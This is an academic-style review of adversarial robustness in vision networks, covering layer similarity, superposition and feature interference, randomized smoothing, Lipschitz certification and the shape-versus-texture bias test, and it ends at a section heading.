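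This first phase may depend on the attack that Li and Li analysed. Their attack takes a single step whose length is proportional to the gradient, so it starts out weak. The PGD attack of Mądry and colleagues uses only the gradient's sign and moves every pixel value by a fixed amount from the start. Li and Li's proof does not cover PGD, and they leave multi-step attacks and deep networks to future work. The result also depends on the assumption that the fragile feature is much denser than the robust one, which makes $B$ grow faster.

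Li and Li looked for the same pattern in larger networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They used the layer-matching procedure of Ilyas and colleagues to build a robust and a non-robust version of each dataset, then tracked how well a network classified both versions during training. Standard training mainly raised accuracy on the non-robust images. Adversarial training limited this gain and raised accuracy on the robust images. The test is partly circular because the non-robust images were built from a standard network and the robust images from an adversarially trained one. A network tends to do well on images built from another network trained the same way.

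## What robust training does to the hidden layers

Li and Li could follow individual features through training because they built the data themselves. For robust networks trained on photographs, researchers have had to study the hidden layers indirectly. Some compare the activations of whole layers, and others estimate how many features a layer encodes and how much those features' directions overlap.

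### Scoring the similarity of two layers

Two layers can encode the same information in different units, so comparing them unit by unit is of little use. A common alternative is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers group the same set of images. A researcher passes the images through the network and records one layer's activations in a matrix $X$, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and the other layer's activations in a matrix $Y$. After subtracting each column's mean, the score is

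$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top,\; YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\;\|YY^\top\|_F}$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ has one entry for every pair of images, which is high when the layer responds to both in the same way. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two layers' matrices. It ranges from 0 when the layers group images in unrelated ways to 1 when they group them identically. Reordering the units or doubling all activations does not change it.

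Suppose four photographs show a cat on grass, a cat on snow, a truck on grass and a truck on snow. One layer has a single unit that outputs +1 for cats and −1 for trucks. Another has a single unit that outputs +1 for grass and −1 for snow. The CKA similarity between these two layers is 0. A layer with both units scores 0.71 against either layer, and a layer with ten copies of the cat unit scores 1 against the layer with one copy.

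The CKA score mostly reflects the directions in which activations vary most, so it can stay high after someone deletes components that matter for accuracy. It can also understate similarity. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) includes a derivation showing that irrelevant noise lowers the CKA of otherwise identical representations.

### Distant layers become more alike

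Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, scored the similarity of every pair of layers in standard and adversarially trained networks. They used Wide ResNets, which have extra channels in each layer, on CIFAR-10, and ordinary ResNets on two small subsets of ImageNet. The L-infinity budgets were 8/255 and 4/255.

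In the standard networks, neighbouring layers formed blocks, with similar activations inside each block and low similarity outside it. In the robust networks these blocks almost disappeared, and layers far apart had similar activations. The activations of a standard and a robust network of the same design had little similarity at any depth.

Cianfarani and colleagues then varied the budget from 2/255 to 16/255 and the width of the network by a factor of eight. The blocks faded as the budget grew and eventually vanished. Narrowing the network also faded them, but only slightly, and at large budgets width made almost no difference. Their summary describes narrowing the network and raising the budget as having similar effects, but the detailed results show that the budget had a much stronger effect.

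They infer that resisting larger perturbations is harder and leaves a network of fixed size with less spare capacity, so its layers specialise less. This fits the finding of Mądry and colleagues that very small networks fail under adversarial training. CKA alone cannot confirm the inference, because a ResNet's shortcut connections carry each block's input forward, and one strong signal that passes through unchanged would also make distant layers look alike.

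The same study compared activations for clean images and attacked versions of them. In standard networks the two were similar for up to the first third of the layers, then diverged until their similarity was near zero at the end. In robust networks they stayed similar until roughly the last ten layers. But attacks still overturned about half of the robust Wide ResNet's correct answers, reducing its accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images from 87.6% to 44.2%. Either the harm arises in the last layers, or the changes in earlier layers are too small for CKA to detect.

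The robust networks also overfitted in their late layers. The first two of three blocks were close to their final state after ten of the 100 passes through the data. After about 30 passes, the loss on attacked validation images began to rise while the training loss kept falling, and the activations of the late layers kept changing. By the end, the network classified 98.2% of attacked training images correctly, more than twice the share it got right on test images.

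*Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) reports the same patterns in networks trained without labels to match altered versions of the same picture. After adversarial training, these networks had similar activations for clean and attacked images, and stronger perturbations during training made distant layers more alike.

### Do robust networks of different designs converge?

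Jones et al. (2022), in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, found evidence on ImageNet that robust networks learn the same features. If they all do, a researcher could study one and apply the results to the rest. The paper's method avoids a weakness of ordinary comparisons, which give too high a similarity score to networks that rely on different features when those features occur together. In photographs, dog ears nearly always appear with dog fur, so a network that relies on ears and one that relies on fur will group the photographs in the same way.

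To separate the features a network uses from those that merely tend to accompany them, they used image inversion, the layer-matching procedure with which Ilyas and colleagues made their "robustified" images. Inverting a photograph through network A keeps only the features that A uses. If network B uses different features, it will respond to the inverted image differently than to the original.

By this measure, standard networks of different architectures were much less similar than earlier comparisons suggested, and similarity between architectures rose with robustness. Robust networks also overlapped with standard networks of many architectures, but the overlap was asymmetric.

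*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the comparison with three more similarity scores and two more datasets, CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The networks were trained with L2 budgets from 0 to 3 on the ImageNet data and up to 1 on CIFAR-10.

| Comparison between architectures | Full ImageNet | 100-class ImageNet and CIFAR-10 |
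|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer, ordinary images | Similarity rises with robustness | A clear rise on only one of four scores |
| Penultimate layer, inverted images | Similarity rises | Similarity rises |

The trend in the original study was therefore not an artifact of CKA, but on ordinary images it depended on the dataset. As robustness increased, pairs of networks gave the same label to fewer ordinary images. This may be partly because clean accuracy was lower, which left more images on which two networks could make different mistakes.

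Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement in predictions to the final layer. Two ImageNet networks had about as similar penultimate activations on images they disagreed about as on images they agreed about, and by most scores the activations were slightly more similar when they disagreed. Retraining only the final layer brought the predictions closer together. Robust networks thus came to rely on more similar features but weighted them differently.

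Networks can also be compared by which changes to an image they ignore. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports that standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 ignored much the same changes as one another. After adversarial training, ResNets also ignored much the same changes as VGG networks, an older design without shortcut connections. This would be expected if adversarial training removes the same fragile features from networks of every design.

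### Why overlapping directions help an attacker

Layer similarity does not measure how many features a layer contains. Elhage and colleagues suggested that this number matters for robustness, because features in superposition have overlapping directions.

Suppose feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, a vector of length one. A later layer reads off feature $j$ by projecting the activations onto $v_j$, which gives

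$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

This sum, called interference, stays small on ordinary images because they activate few features at once. A network can learn a negative bias that removes small readings.

An attacker can make many small overlaps add up. Suppose 50 other features each overlap with the target feature by +0.1 or −0.1, and a bias of −0.3 cancels small readings. An ordinary image might activate three of the 50 at strength 1, which changes the reading by at most 0.3, and the bias cancels that. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.1 can raise the features with positive overlap and lower those with negative overlap. This adds $50 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.5$ to the reading, enough to overcome the bias, while changing the target feature itself adds only 0.1. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the reading by about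 0.07.

The attacker's advantage depends on how the budget is measured. If the attacker must split a fixed L2 length among all 51 features, the overlaps raise the effect on the reading by only about 22%. But the attacker has several chances in a deep network, because features that interference activates in one layer become inputs to the next.

### Whether attacks follow the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this mechanism in a classifier small enough to solve by hand. Each input contains evidence for $k$ classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. A linear encoder $W_e$ squeezes the input into $m$ dimensions, and the network then reads off a score for each class $c$ along a direction $w_c$. The perturbation of a given L2 length that most favours class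 $t$ over class $s$ is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

The attack therefore changes the evidence for an unrelated class whenever that class's direction overlaps with the difference between the other two classes' directions. Perturbations found by PGD matched this prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. In a linear network this match is almost guaranteed, since the formula is the gradient that PGD follows. Experiments that varied the overlap were more informative. With as many dimensions as classes, the class directions were at right angles, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial example. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight.

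The experiment also suggests why attacks transfer. Networks tend to arrange features that often occur together in ways that limit interference between them. When the inputs were strongly correlated, separately trained networks therefore learned similar arrangements, and attacks transferred between them 98% of the time, compared with 5% when the inputs were uncorrelated.

Stevinson and colleagues looked for the same structure in vision transformers by inserting a narrow layer of $m$ units just before the class scores. On CIFAR-10 with $m = 2$, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of the eight classes not involved in it, with a correlation of 0.89. With $m = 10$ the correlation was 0.16.

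But widening this layer did little for robustness. The average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, yet accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Overlap at the last layer therefore did not explain why these transformers stayed fragile, although overlap in earlier layers may have contributed. Stevinson and colleagues cite the result as evidence that a shortage of capacity does not explain the vulnerability. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, and they leave the effect of adversarial training to future work.

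### What adversarial training removes from a toy model

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, did study adversarial training, first in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. This network has no labels. It compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct all 100:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature, so the experimenter can read the overlaps between features directly from the weights. The experimenter also controls superposition by choosing how often features are zero. The network represents more features when they are rarer.

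Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks, varying the chance that a feature is active from 100% down to 10%. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to an L2 attack one tenth the length of the input, except that vulnerability dipped when the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. An active feature then gives its partner a negative value, which the ReLU sets to zero.

Gorton and Lewis then trained new networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. For the same data, these networks encoded fewer features per dimension than standard ones. In the pair of networks whose feature overlaps they compared, average interference was about half as large in the robust network as in the standard one. Their informal explanation is that standard training only has to keep interference low on average, while adversarial training also has to keep it low in the worst case the attacker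 can construct. Some robust networks were harder to attack than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the feature directions matters as well as their number.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, examined which features adversarial training removes. The study used the same toy model, with 30 strong features (values up to 6) and 70 weak ones (values up to 0.2) that stood in for non-robust features. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features, shrinking their columns in $W$ to almost nothing. The standard network kept all 100 features at the two highest sparsity levels.

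This shows that adversarial training can discard features that standard training encodes. But the data made the outcome very likely. The weak features have a thirtieth of the amplitude of the strong ones, so losing a weak feature adds about a 900th as much squared error as losing a strong one. The attack can change an input by up to a tenth of the average input length, which under Elimadi's recipe is roughly 1, or five times the largest value a weak feature can take. The attacker can therefore overwhelm any weak feature. A fairer test would include fragile features whose loss would add a lot of error, like the average of 10,000 weak signals in the example of Tsipras and colleagues.

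Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had more harmful interference than the kept ones, which is harder to accept. The paper defines the interference matrix as $WW^\top$, a 20 × 20 matrix that compares hidden units, but the overlaps between features are in $W^\top W$, which is 100 × 100. This may be a slip in notation. Elimadi also scales every column to the same length before measuring overlap, and a dropped feature's column is so short that its direction may be mostly an artifact of training. Neither problem affects the count of 70, which uses only the lengths of the columns.

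### Fewer features or more in real classifiers

The true features of a real classifier are unknown, so researchers estimate them with sparse autoencoders, which typically learn several times as many directions as the layer has dimensions. Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on existing ResNet-18 networks, which had been trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Whether the autoencoders could use 8, 16 or 32 directions per reconstruction, their error was lower on the more robust networks. More features with more overlap should be harder to reconstruct, so Gorton and Lewis take the lower error as a sign of reduced superposition.

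They also counted the active directions for clean and attacked images. At the last stage of the network, the average was 126 for clean images, 128 under the one-step FGSM attack and 351 under PGD. The rise under PGD is what one would expect if attacks work by switching on many interfering features. It could also occur because attacked images produce activations unlike those of ordinary images, which an autoencoder may need more directions to fit. A check by Stevinson and colleagues on a different vision transformer is mildly reassuring. When they replaced the activations of attacked images with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the attack still succeeded at least 89% of the time, so the reconstruction kept most of what had fooled the network.

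A study published in December 2025 reached a different result. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count features by how evenly a layer uses them. They train an autoencoder on the layer and calculate each direction's share $p_i$ of the total activation over many images. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

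$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Four directions with equal shares of the activation count as 4 effective features. If one takes 70% and the others 10% each, they count as about 2.6. Dividing the number of effective features, $F$, by the number of units gives the degree of superposition, and a value above 1 means that features must share dimensions. In toy models with known features, this estimate correlated at 0.94 with the true degree of superposition.

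Bereska and colleagues applied the measure to networks trained with PGD on MNIST, on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and on CIFAR-10. They varied the number of classes and the size of the network. If superposition alone caused the vulnerability, adversarial training should have reduced the count everywhere, but it did not:

| Network and task | Change in effective features with adversarial training |
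|---|---|
| Small networks, two classes | Up to 2 times as many |
| Small networks, ten classes | Up to 60% fewer, mainly in early layers |
| Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units, any number of classes | Fewer |
| Single-layer networks with 512 hidden units, even with ten classes | More |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, late layers | Up to 4 times as many |
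| The same ResNet-18 at a quarter of the width, late layers | No growth |

They propose that the outcome depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one without it has to drop features. They suggest that the ResNet prunes the simple image statistics encoded in its early layers because small pixel changes easily exploit them, while its later layers can safely encode more.

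### Whether task difficulty reconciles the two results

This account could explain why Gorton and Lewis found less superposition. Their toy model has five times as many features as dimensions, and their ResNet-18 had to separate 1,000 ImageNet classes, a much harder task for that type of network than separating the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Both models would count as short of capacity, a condition in which Bereska and colleagues also see features disappear. Cianfarani and colleagues found that specialisation weakens at larger budgets, which also fits this explanation.

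The evidence is incomplete. Bereska and colleagues did not test ImageNet, and they list several results that their account doesn't explain. Some two-class networks had fewer features than three-class ones, and moderate adversarial training sometimes raised the count while stronger training lowered it. The two groups also measured different things. The changes for the ResNet are ratios to the standard network, so growth in the late layers need not mean more interference there. If a layer's effective features rise from a fifth of its width to four fifths, the count has grown fourfold, but the layer still has room to give each feature its own direction.

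The lower reconstruction error that Gorton and Lewis attributed to reduced superposition could have other explanations. They could think of no other cause, and argued that correctly predicting such a surprising result supports their hypothesis. But the error also depends on how many directions the activations vary along. If a layer's activations varied along only eight directions, an autoencoder could reconstruct them exactly with eight active elements, however much the underlying features overlapped. Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations, which removes differences in scale but not in the number of directions.

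Interference can increase even when activations vary along fewer directions. When Stevinson and colleagues strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the number of directions along which a CIFAR-10 transformer's activations varied fell from about 29 to about six. The correlation between class overlaps and the effects of attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The six-direction activations would probably be easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct, and a researcher using reconstruction error as a proxy for superposition would conclude that superposition had fallen.

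Gorton and Lewis also say the four stages of their ImageNet ResNet-18 are 256 to 2,048 channels wide, but those are the widths of a ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-18 has 64 to 512. If only the text is wrong, the results stand, but if the networks were different, the comparison with the ResNet-18 of Bereska and colleagues is less direct.

Feature counts from autoencoders depend on the autoencoder's settings. Bereska and colleagues found that when the penalty on activations was too weak, the count kept growing with the dictionary, because the autoencoder split single features into several. They recommend comparing only networks analysed with identical settings. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) notes that in language models, autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds often find substantially different sets of features. A change in the number of features therefore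 does not show which ones a robust network gained or lost. Bereska and colleagues suggest training one autoencoder jointly on a standard and a robust network, which could show whether the late layers replace fragile features with robust ones or add new variants alongside them.

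## What randomized smoothing and Lipschitz limits do to features

Adversarial training changes only a classifier's weights, so researchers can examine the same network that labels the images. In randomized smoothing, a vote over the base classifier's predictions decides the label, but researchers can examine only the base classifier. Training it on noisy images can change its hidden features, while the vote changes only how the classifier turns those features into an answer.

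### From noisy copies to a certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave smoothing its standard guarantee and tested it on ImageNet. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train the base classifier on images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, keeping the original labels.
2. At test time, make 100 noisy copies of the image and take the base classifier's most common label as the candidate answer.
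3. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label. The copies have to be new, because the ones that picked the candidate would bias the count in its favour.
4. From the count, calculate a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the candidate label. The bound holds with 99.9% confidence.
5. If the bound is above one half, return the label and a certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

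Let $p_A$ be the probability of the top class among noisy copies and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer under every perturbation whose L2 length is less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into the point on a standard normal curve that has that much probability below it. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a top-class probability of 0.9 and a runner-up probability of 0.1, the points are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. Within that distance, an attacker could change one colour value by 163 steps out of 255, or all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image by less than half a step each.

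The proof rests on the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies. Moving the image by $\delta$ moves its whole cloud, and if the move is short compared with $\sigma$, most of the new cloud lies where the old one did. The base classifier does the most damage if all the copies it labels differently lie on the side towards which the image moves. In that worst case the top class's probability falls to

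$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 can lower the top class's vote share from 0.9 to 0.75 at worst, and one of length 0.64 can lower it to 0.5, where the vote is tied. Cohen and colleagues also showed that nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

Sampling reduces the certified radius slightly. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate label, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. With that many copies, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most about 3.8 times the noise level. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds with a ResNet-50 as the base classifier.

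| Noise level | Clean accuracy | Correct and certified, at the L2 radii where this noise level did best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0 and 19% at radius 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |

These figures come from 500 ImageNet images. More noise makes larger radii possible but destroys more of the picture, so clean accuracy falls.

### Training on noise changes the network

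The theorem holds for any base classifier, however it was trained, but a standard network would make a poor one. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on every value of an ImageNet image has an L2 length of about 194, some 300 times the certified radius in the example, so a noisy copy lies far from every image a standard network was trained on. Training on noisy images changes the network's weights so that its votes on noisy copies agree.

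Random noise mostly cancels out in a feature that adds up many pixels. Averaging each 4×4 block of a 224×224 image gives a 56×56 image in which noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 falls to 0.125. This is why larger images tolerate more noise before their content disappears, as Cohen and colleagues observed. Noise cancels much less in a feature that depends on a few pixels, so training on noise should push a network towards coarser patterns.

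But adversarial training does not always keep coarse or widely spread features. The task of Tsipras and colleagues has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 is added to every feature, the average of the weak features is still right 99.6% of the time, while the strong feature drops to 93%. A classifier trained on this noise would go on using the average, which an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.06 can reverse. In L2, however, the average is more robust, because cancelling it takes a perturbation of length 3, compared with 1 for the strong feature. Gaussian smoothing and L-infinity adversarial training can therefore favour different features.

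Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, measured how much training on noise changes the base network, before any vote over noisy copies. They estimated its local Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in the image, by searching within an L2 distance of 0.15. For a 110-layer ResNet, the estimate was 235 after training without noise, 27 with noise of 0.12, 19 with 0.5 and 3.8 with 1.0. The search can miss the true maximum, so the true values may be higher. The estimates also cover only the network's output, so we can't tell from them which hidden features changed. The standard certified radius ignores this extra smoothness, which Delattre and colleagues think helps explain why smoothed classifiers withstand larger attacks than their certificates cover.

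### Averaging changes only the final function

The effect of the vote is easiest to see if the smoothed classifier averages the base classifier's scores instead of counting labels. For a class score $f$, the smoothed score is $\hat f(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x+\varepsilon)]$, where $\varepsilon$ is the Gaussian noise. Differentiating gives two equivalent formulas for its input gradient:

$$\nabla \hat f(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\, f(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

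The first formula weights each noise pattern by the score of the copy that contains it. A pattern $\varepsilon$ and its opposite $-\varepsilon$ are equally likely, so they cancel if their copies get the same score. Otherwise, the difference shifts the gradient towards the pattern whose copy scores higher. The gradient therefore keeps only directions that change the score consistently across the noisy copies.

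Suppose that along some direction a class score rises by 0.1 per unit of distance, plus a ripple of amplitude 0.2 that repeats once per unit. The ripple's slope reaches 1.26, so at most points the ripple dominates the ordinary gradient. Averaging the score over Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 multiplies the ripple by about 0.007. This reduces the ripple's slope to at most about 0.009 and leaves the trend's slope at 0.1.

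Averaging over noise removes unevenness in a classifier's output over distances shorter than the noise, but this doesn't necessarily remove fragile features. Cohen and colleagues showed that smoothing a linear two-class classifier gives back the same classifier, so if it relies on a feature that a small perturbation can reverse, it relies on that feature just as much after smoothing. In a network, the unevenness may come from many features interacting, and averaging hides it without changing the weights.

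### Images made by following the smoothed gradient

Kaur and colleagues tested whether smoothed networks have perceptually aligned gradients, as adversarially trained networks do. They compared three ImageNet classifiers: a standard network, an adversarially trained one, and a ResNet-50 trained and smoothed with noise of 0.5. For each network, they changed a photograph in 300 steps to raise the score of a target class. For the smoothed network, each step followed the average gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image. The standard network's images looked like noisier versions of the original, while those from both robust networks gained visible parts of the target class.

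They also started from blurry random images drawn to match a class's overall statistics. The smoothed network turned these into recognisable objects that often lacked coherence, such as several overlapping solar dishes. At a noise level of 1.0, the steps tended to produce one coherent object, while at 0.25 they scattered parts of the object across the image.

The comparison does not separate the effect of training on noise from the effect of averaging, because the smoothed network had both and the standard network had neither. Separating them would take two more classifiers, a standard network with averaging and a noise-trained network without it. When Kaur and colleagues used one noisy copy per step instead of 20, the images were only slightly less developed (a terrier had fewer ears), and using more than 20 made no clear difference. This suggests that much of the effect comes from the trained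 weights, but it isn't conclusive, because 300 steps with fresh noise would themselves average over many copies. Kaur and colleagues judged all the images by eye.

As another control, Kaur and colleagues repeated their procedure with a base classifier trained to resist attacks on the smoothed classifier. This earlier training method had raised certified accuracy considerably, but they saw no large difference in the images. It would therefore be unwise to rank robust networks by how good their gradient images look.

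Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, later offered a theoretical link between noise training and gradients. For a small noise variance $s$ (the square of the standard deviation), they showed that the training loss is approximately

$$L_{\text{noise}} \approx L_{\text{clean}} + \frac{s}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y|x) \cdot \nabla_x \log p(x|y)\big]$$

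The first gradient in the product points toward greater confidence in the correct label, and the second points toward images more typical of the class. Pang and colleagues take this as a sign that learning from noise has something in common with learning to generate images.

The sign of the term is a problem for that reading. Training lowers the loss, so it lowers the product, which pushes the network's gradient away from the direction of more typical images, whereas perceptually aligned gradients point towards them. Integrating by parts gives a plainer interpretation, because it turns the extra term into $s/2$ times the average curvature of the loss around the training images. Training on noise then penalizes sharp bends in the loss, which is consistent with the lower sensitivity that Delattre and colleagues measured. The approximation also holds only for small noise, and the noise in these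 experiments is large. Pang and colleagues say that their explanations are not conclusive.

### Limiting how far each layer can stretch a change

Smoothing makes a function less sensitive after the fact. Other researchers build networks whose sensitivity has a known limit from the start. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, explain how the limit yields a certificate. If class scores are $L$-Lipschitz in the L2 norm, the predicted label cannot change within a radius of

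$$\frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

For $L = 1$ and top scores of 1.2 and 0.5, the radius is about 0.49. Calculating it takes one pass through the network and no random sampling.

A useful $L$ is hard to find. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a valid $L$, where a linear layer's limit is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector and ReLU's limit is 1. For ordinary networks, this product is too large to be useful. Delattre and colleagues calculated a product of about 23 billion for the ResNet with a local estimate of 235.

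Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep every layer's limit at 1:

- A training penalty pushes each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, which preserves lengths. The result is only approximately 1-Lipschitz.
- A formula computes the weights from freely adjustable numbers in such a way that the layer can never stretch its input.
- The optimiser moves only from one orthogonal matrix to another, so the limit holds throughout training.

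The network also has to learn large gaps between its scores, or its certified radii will be valid but tiny. A large gap alone is little evidence of robustness. On one CIFAR-10 image, a standard ResNet-56 had a gap of 10.2, but a perturbation within an L2 distance of 0.07 closed it, while a Lipschitz-limited network's prediction stayed the same up to a distance of at least 0.24.

In a 1-Lipschitz network, adding a pattern of L2 length 0.1 to an image can change any class score by at most 0.1, whereas a standard network can amplify the same pattern from layer to layer until it decides the label. The self-attention layers of transformers have no finite Lipschitz limit, so researchers have to modify a vision transformer before they can certify it using a Lipschitz limit. According to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has yet been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

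Brau and colleagues also show that randomized smoothing is a Lipschitz limit. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to each smoothed class probability gives a score that is $1/\sigma$-Lipschitz whatever the base classifier does. In the example with noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, the two scores are 1.28 and −1.28. Each can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the gap of 2.56 shrinks by at most 4 per unit and cannot close within a distance of 0.64, the radius given by Cohen and colleagues' formula. Smoothing limits the final probabilities but not how much the base classifier's layers can amplify changes.

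In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) tried to use the Lipschitz limit for interpretability as well. Their network turns an image into a short list of numbers, 16 for MNIST digits and 64 for colour images. It compares this list with one example image per class, called a prototype, and gives the image the label of the nearest prototype. During training, a penalty applies whenever adding noise to an image moves its list by more than 0.032 times the length of the noise.

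On MNIST, the classifier kept 52.9% accuracy under a PGD attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.20, while every version without the penalty fell close to zero. Khan and colleagues say it failed only when the digits were altered so much that a person might not recognise them. That claim looks too generous, and they did not test it with people. MNIST digits are nearly white strokes on black, and a budget of 0.20 leaves the strokes at 80% brightness or more and the background at 20% or less. Most people could still read these digits, but the classifier got almost half of them wrong.

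The results on colour images were weaker, as the paper acknowledges. On CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the classifier's predictions changed at perturbation budgets where people would still see the original object. The penalty lowered clean accuracy from 79.2% to 76.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.4% to 67.2% on Imagenette. It also does not strictly enforce the Lipschitz limit. After training, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still exceeded the limit, so the measured robustness is not certified.

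### What a certificate leaves open

As Brau and colleagues point out, a certificate does not guarantee a correct answer, and a confidently wrong classifier can be certified to give the same wrong answer throughout the radius.

A smoothing certificate doesn't identify the features behind the classifier's answer, because its radius depends only on the noise level and the vote shares. Suppose one base classifier recognises a cat on a sofa by the cat's outline and another by the sofa. If each labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog", under noise with standard deviation 0.5, both get a radius of 0.64. The certificate does guarantee that if a perturbation shorter than 0.64 can erase a signal, erasing it that way won't change the smoothed answer for that image. Erasing an outline, fur or a sofa takes a far larger perturbation, so the certificate doesn't rule out reliance on any of them.

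A researcher might examine the base classifier's hidden layers to find out which features matter, but the certificate does not cover that network. Cohen and colleagues note that the smoothed classifier "is not itself a neural network", so it has no hidden layers to examine. The base classifier alone may change its answer under a perturbation much smaller than 0.64. It may also label the clean photograph differently from the vote, because it learned from noisy images and the vote never includes its answer on the clean photograph.

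Averaging a smoothed classifier's hidden activations over noisy copies of an image does not show how it reached its prediction. A unit with an activation of 4 on a quarter of the copies and 0 on the rest has an average of 1, and later layers would respond differently to 1 than to 4 or 0. Recording the activations for each copy, then comparing the copies that voted for the winning class with those that did not, is more faithful. Another option is the gradient of the smoothed score, which describes the averaged function itself. A Lipschitz-limited network avoids the problem because its certificate applies to the same layers researchers can inspect.

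## Measuring whether a network relies on shape or texture

Researchers test whether a network relies on shape or texture by altering images. They either combine the shape of one class with the texture of another or weaken one of the two. These tests are needed because a correct answer or a certified radius doesn't show whether the network recognised a cat by its outline or its fur.

### The cue-conflict test

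Geirhos and colleagues started from 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds and 48 texture images, such as close-ups of elephant skin. The images covered 16 everyday categories, including cat, elephant, clock and truck. All four networks classified every image correctly, so their errors on combined images could not come from failing to recognise the originals.

Each image combined an object photograph with a texture image through neural style transfer. This algorithm adjusts an image's pixels until its activations in a pretrained network resemble the photograph's, which preserves the object's layout. At the same time, it makes the correlations between the network's channels resemble those for the texture image, which preserves the texture but not its position. There were five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. The analysis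 left out the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

Ten people took the main test. Each image appeared for 200 or 300 milliseconds (the paper gives both figures), followed by a noise pattern that limits further visual processing. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 category icons, and the instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the same images, and the researchers mapped their 1,000 ImageNet classes onto the 16 categories. The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

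$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

People scored 95.9%. The networks, all convolutional and trained on ImageNet, scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

Two control experiments help interpret this gap. In one, Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to ignore shape and report the texture, but these participants still showed a substantial shape bias. In the other, the researchers made the conflicting images by cutting object silhouettes out of texture images instead of using style transfer. The networks had a weaker texture bias on these images, so the score depends partly on how the images are made.

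### Different networks with the same score

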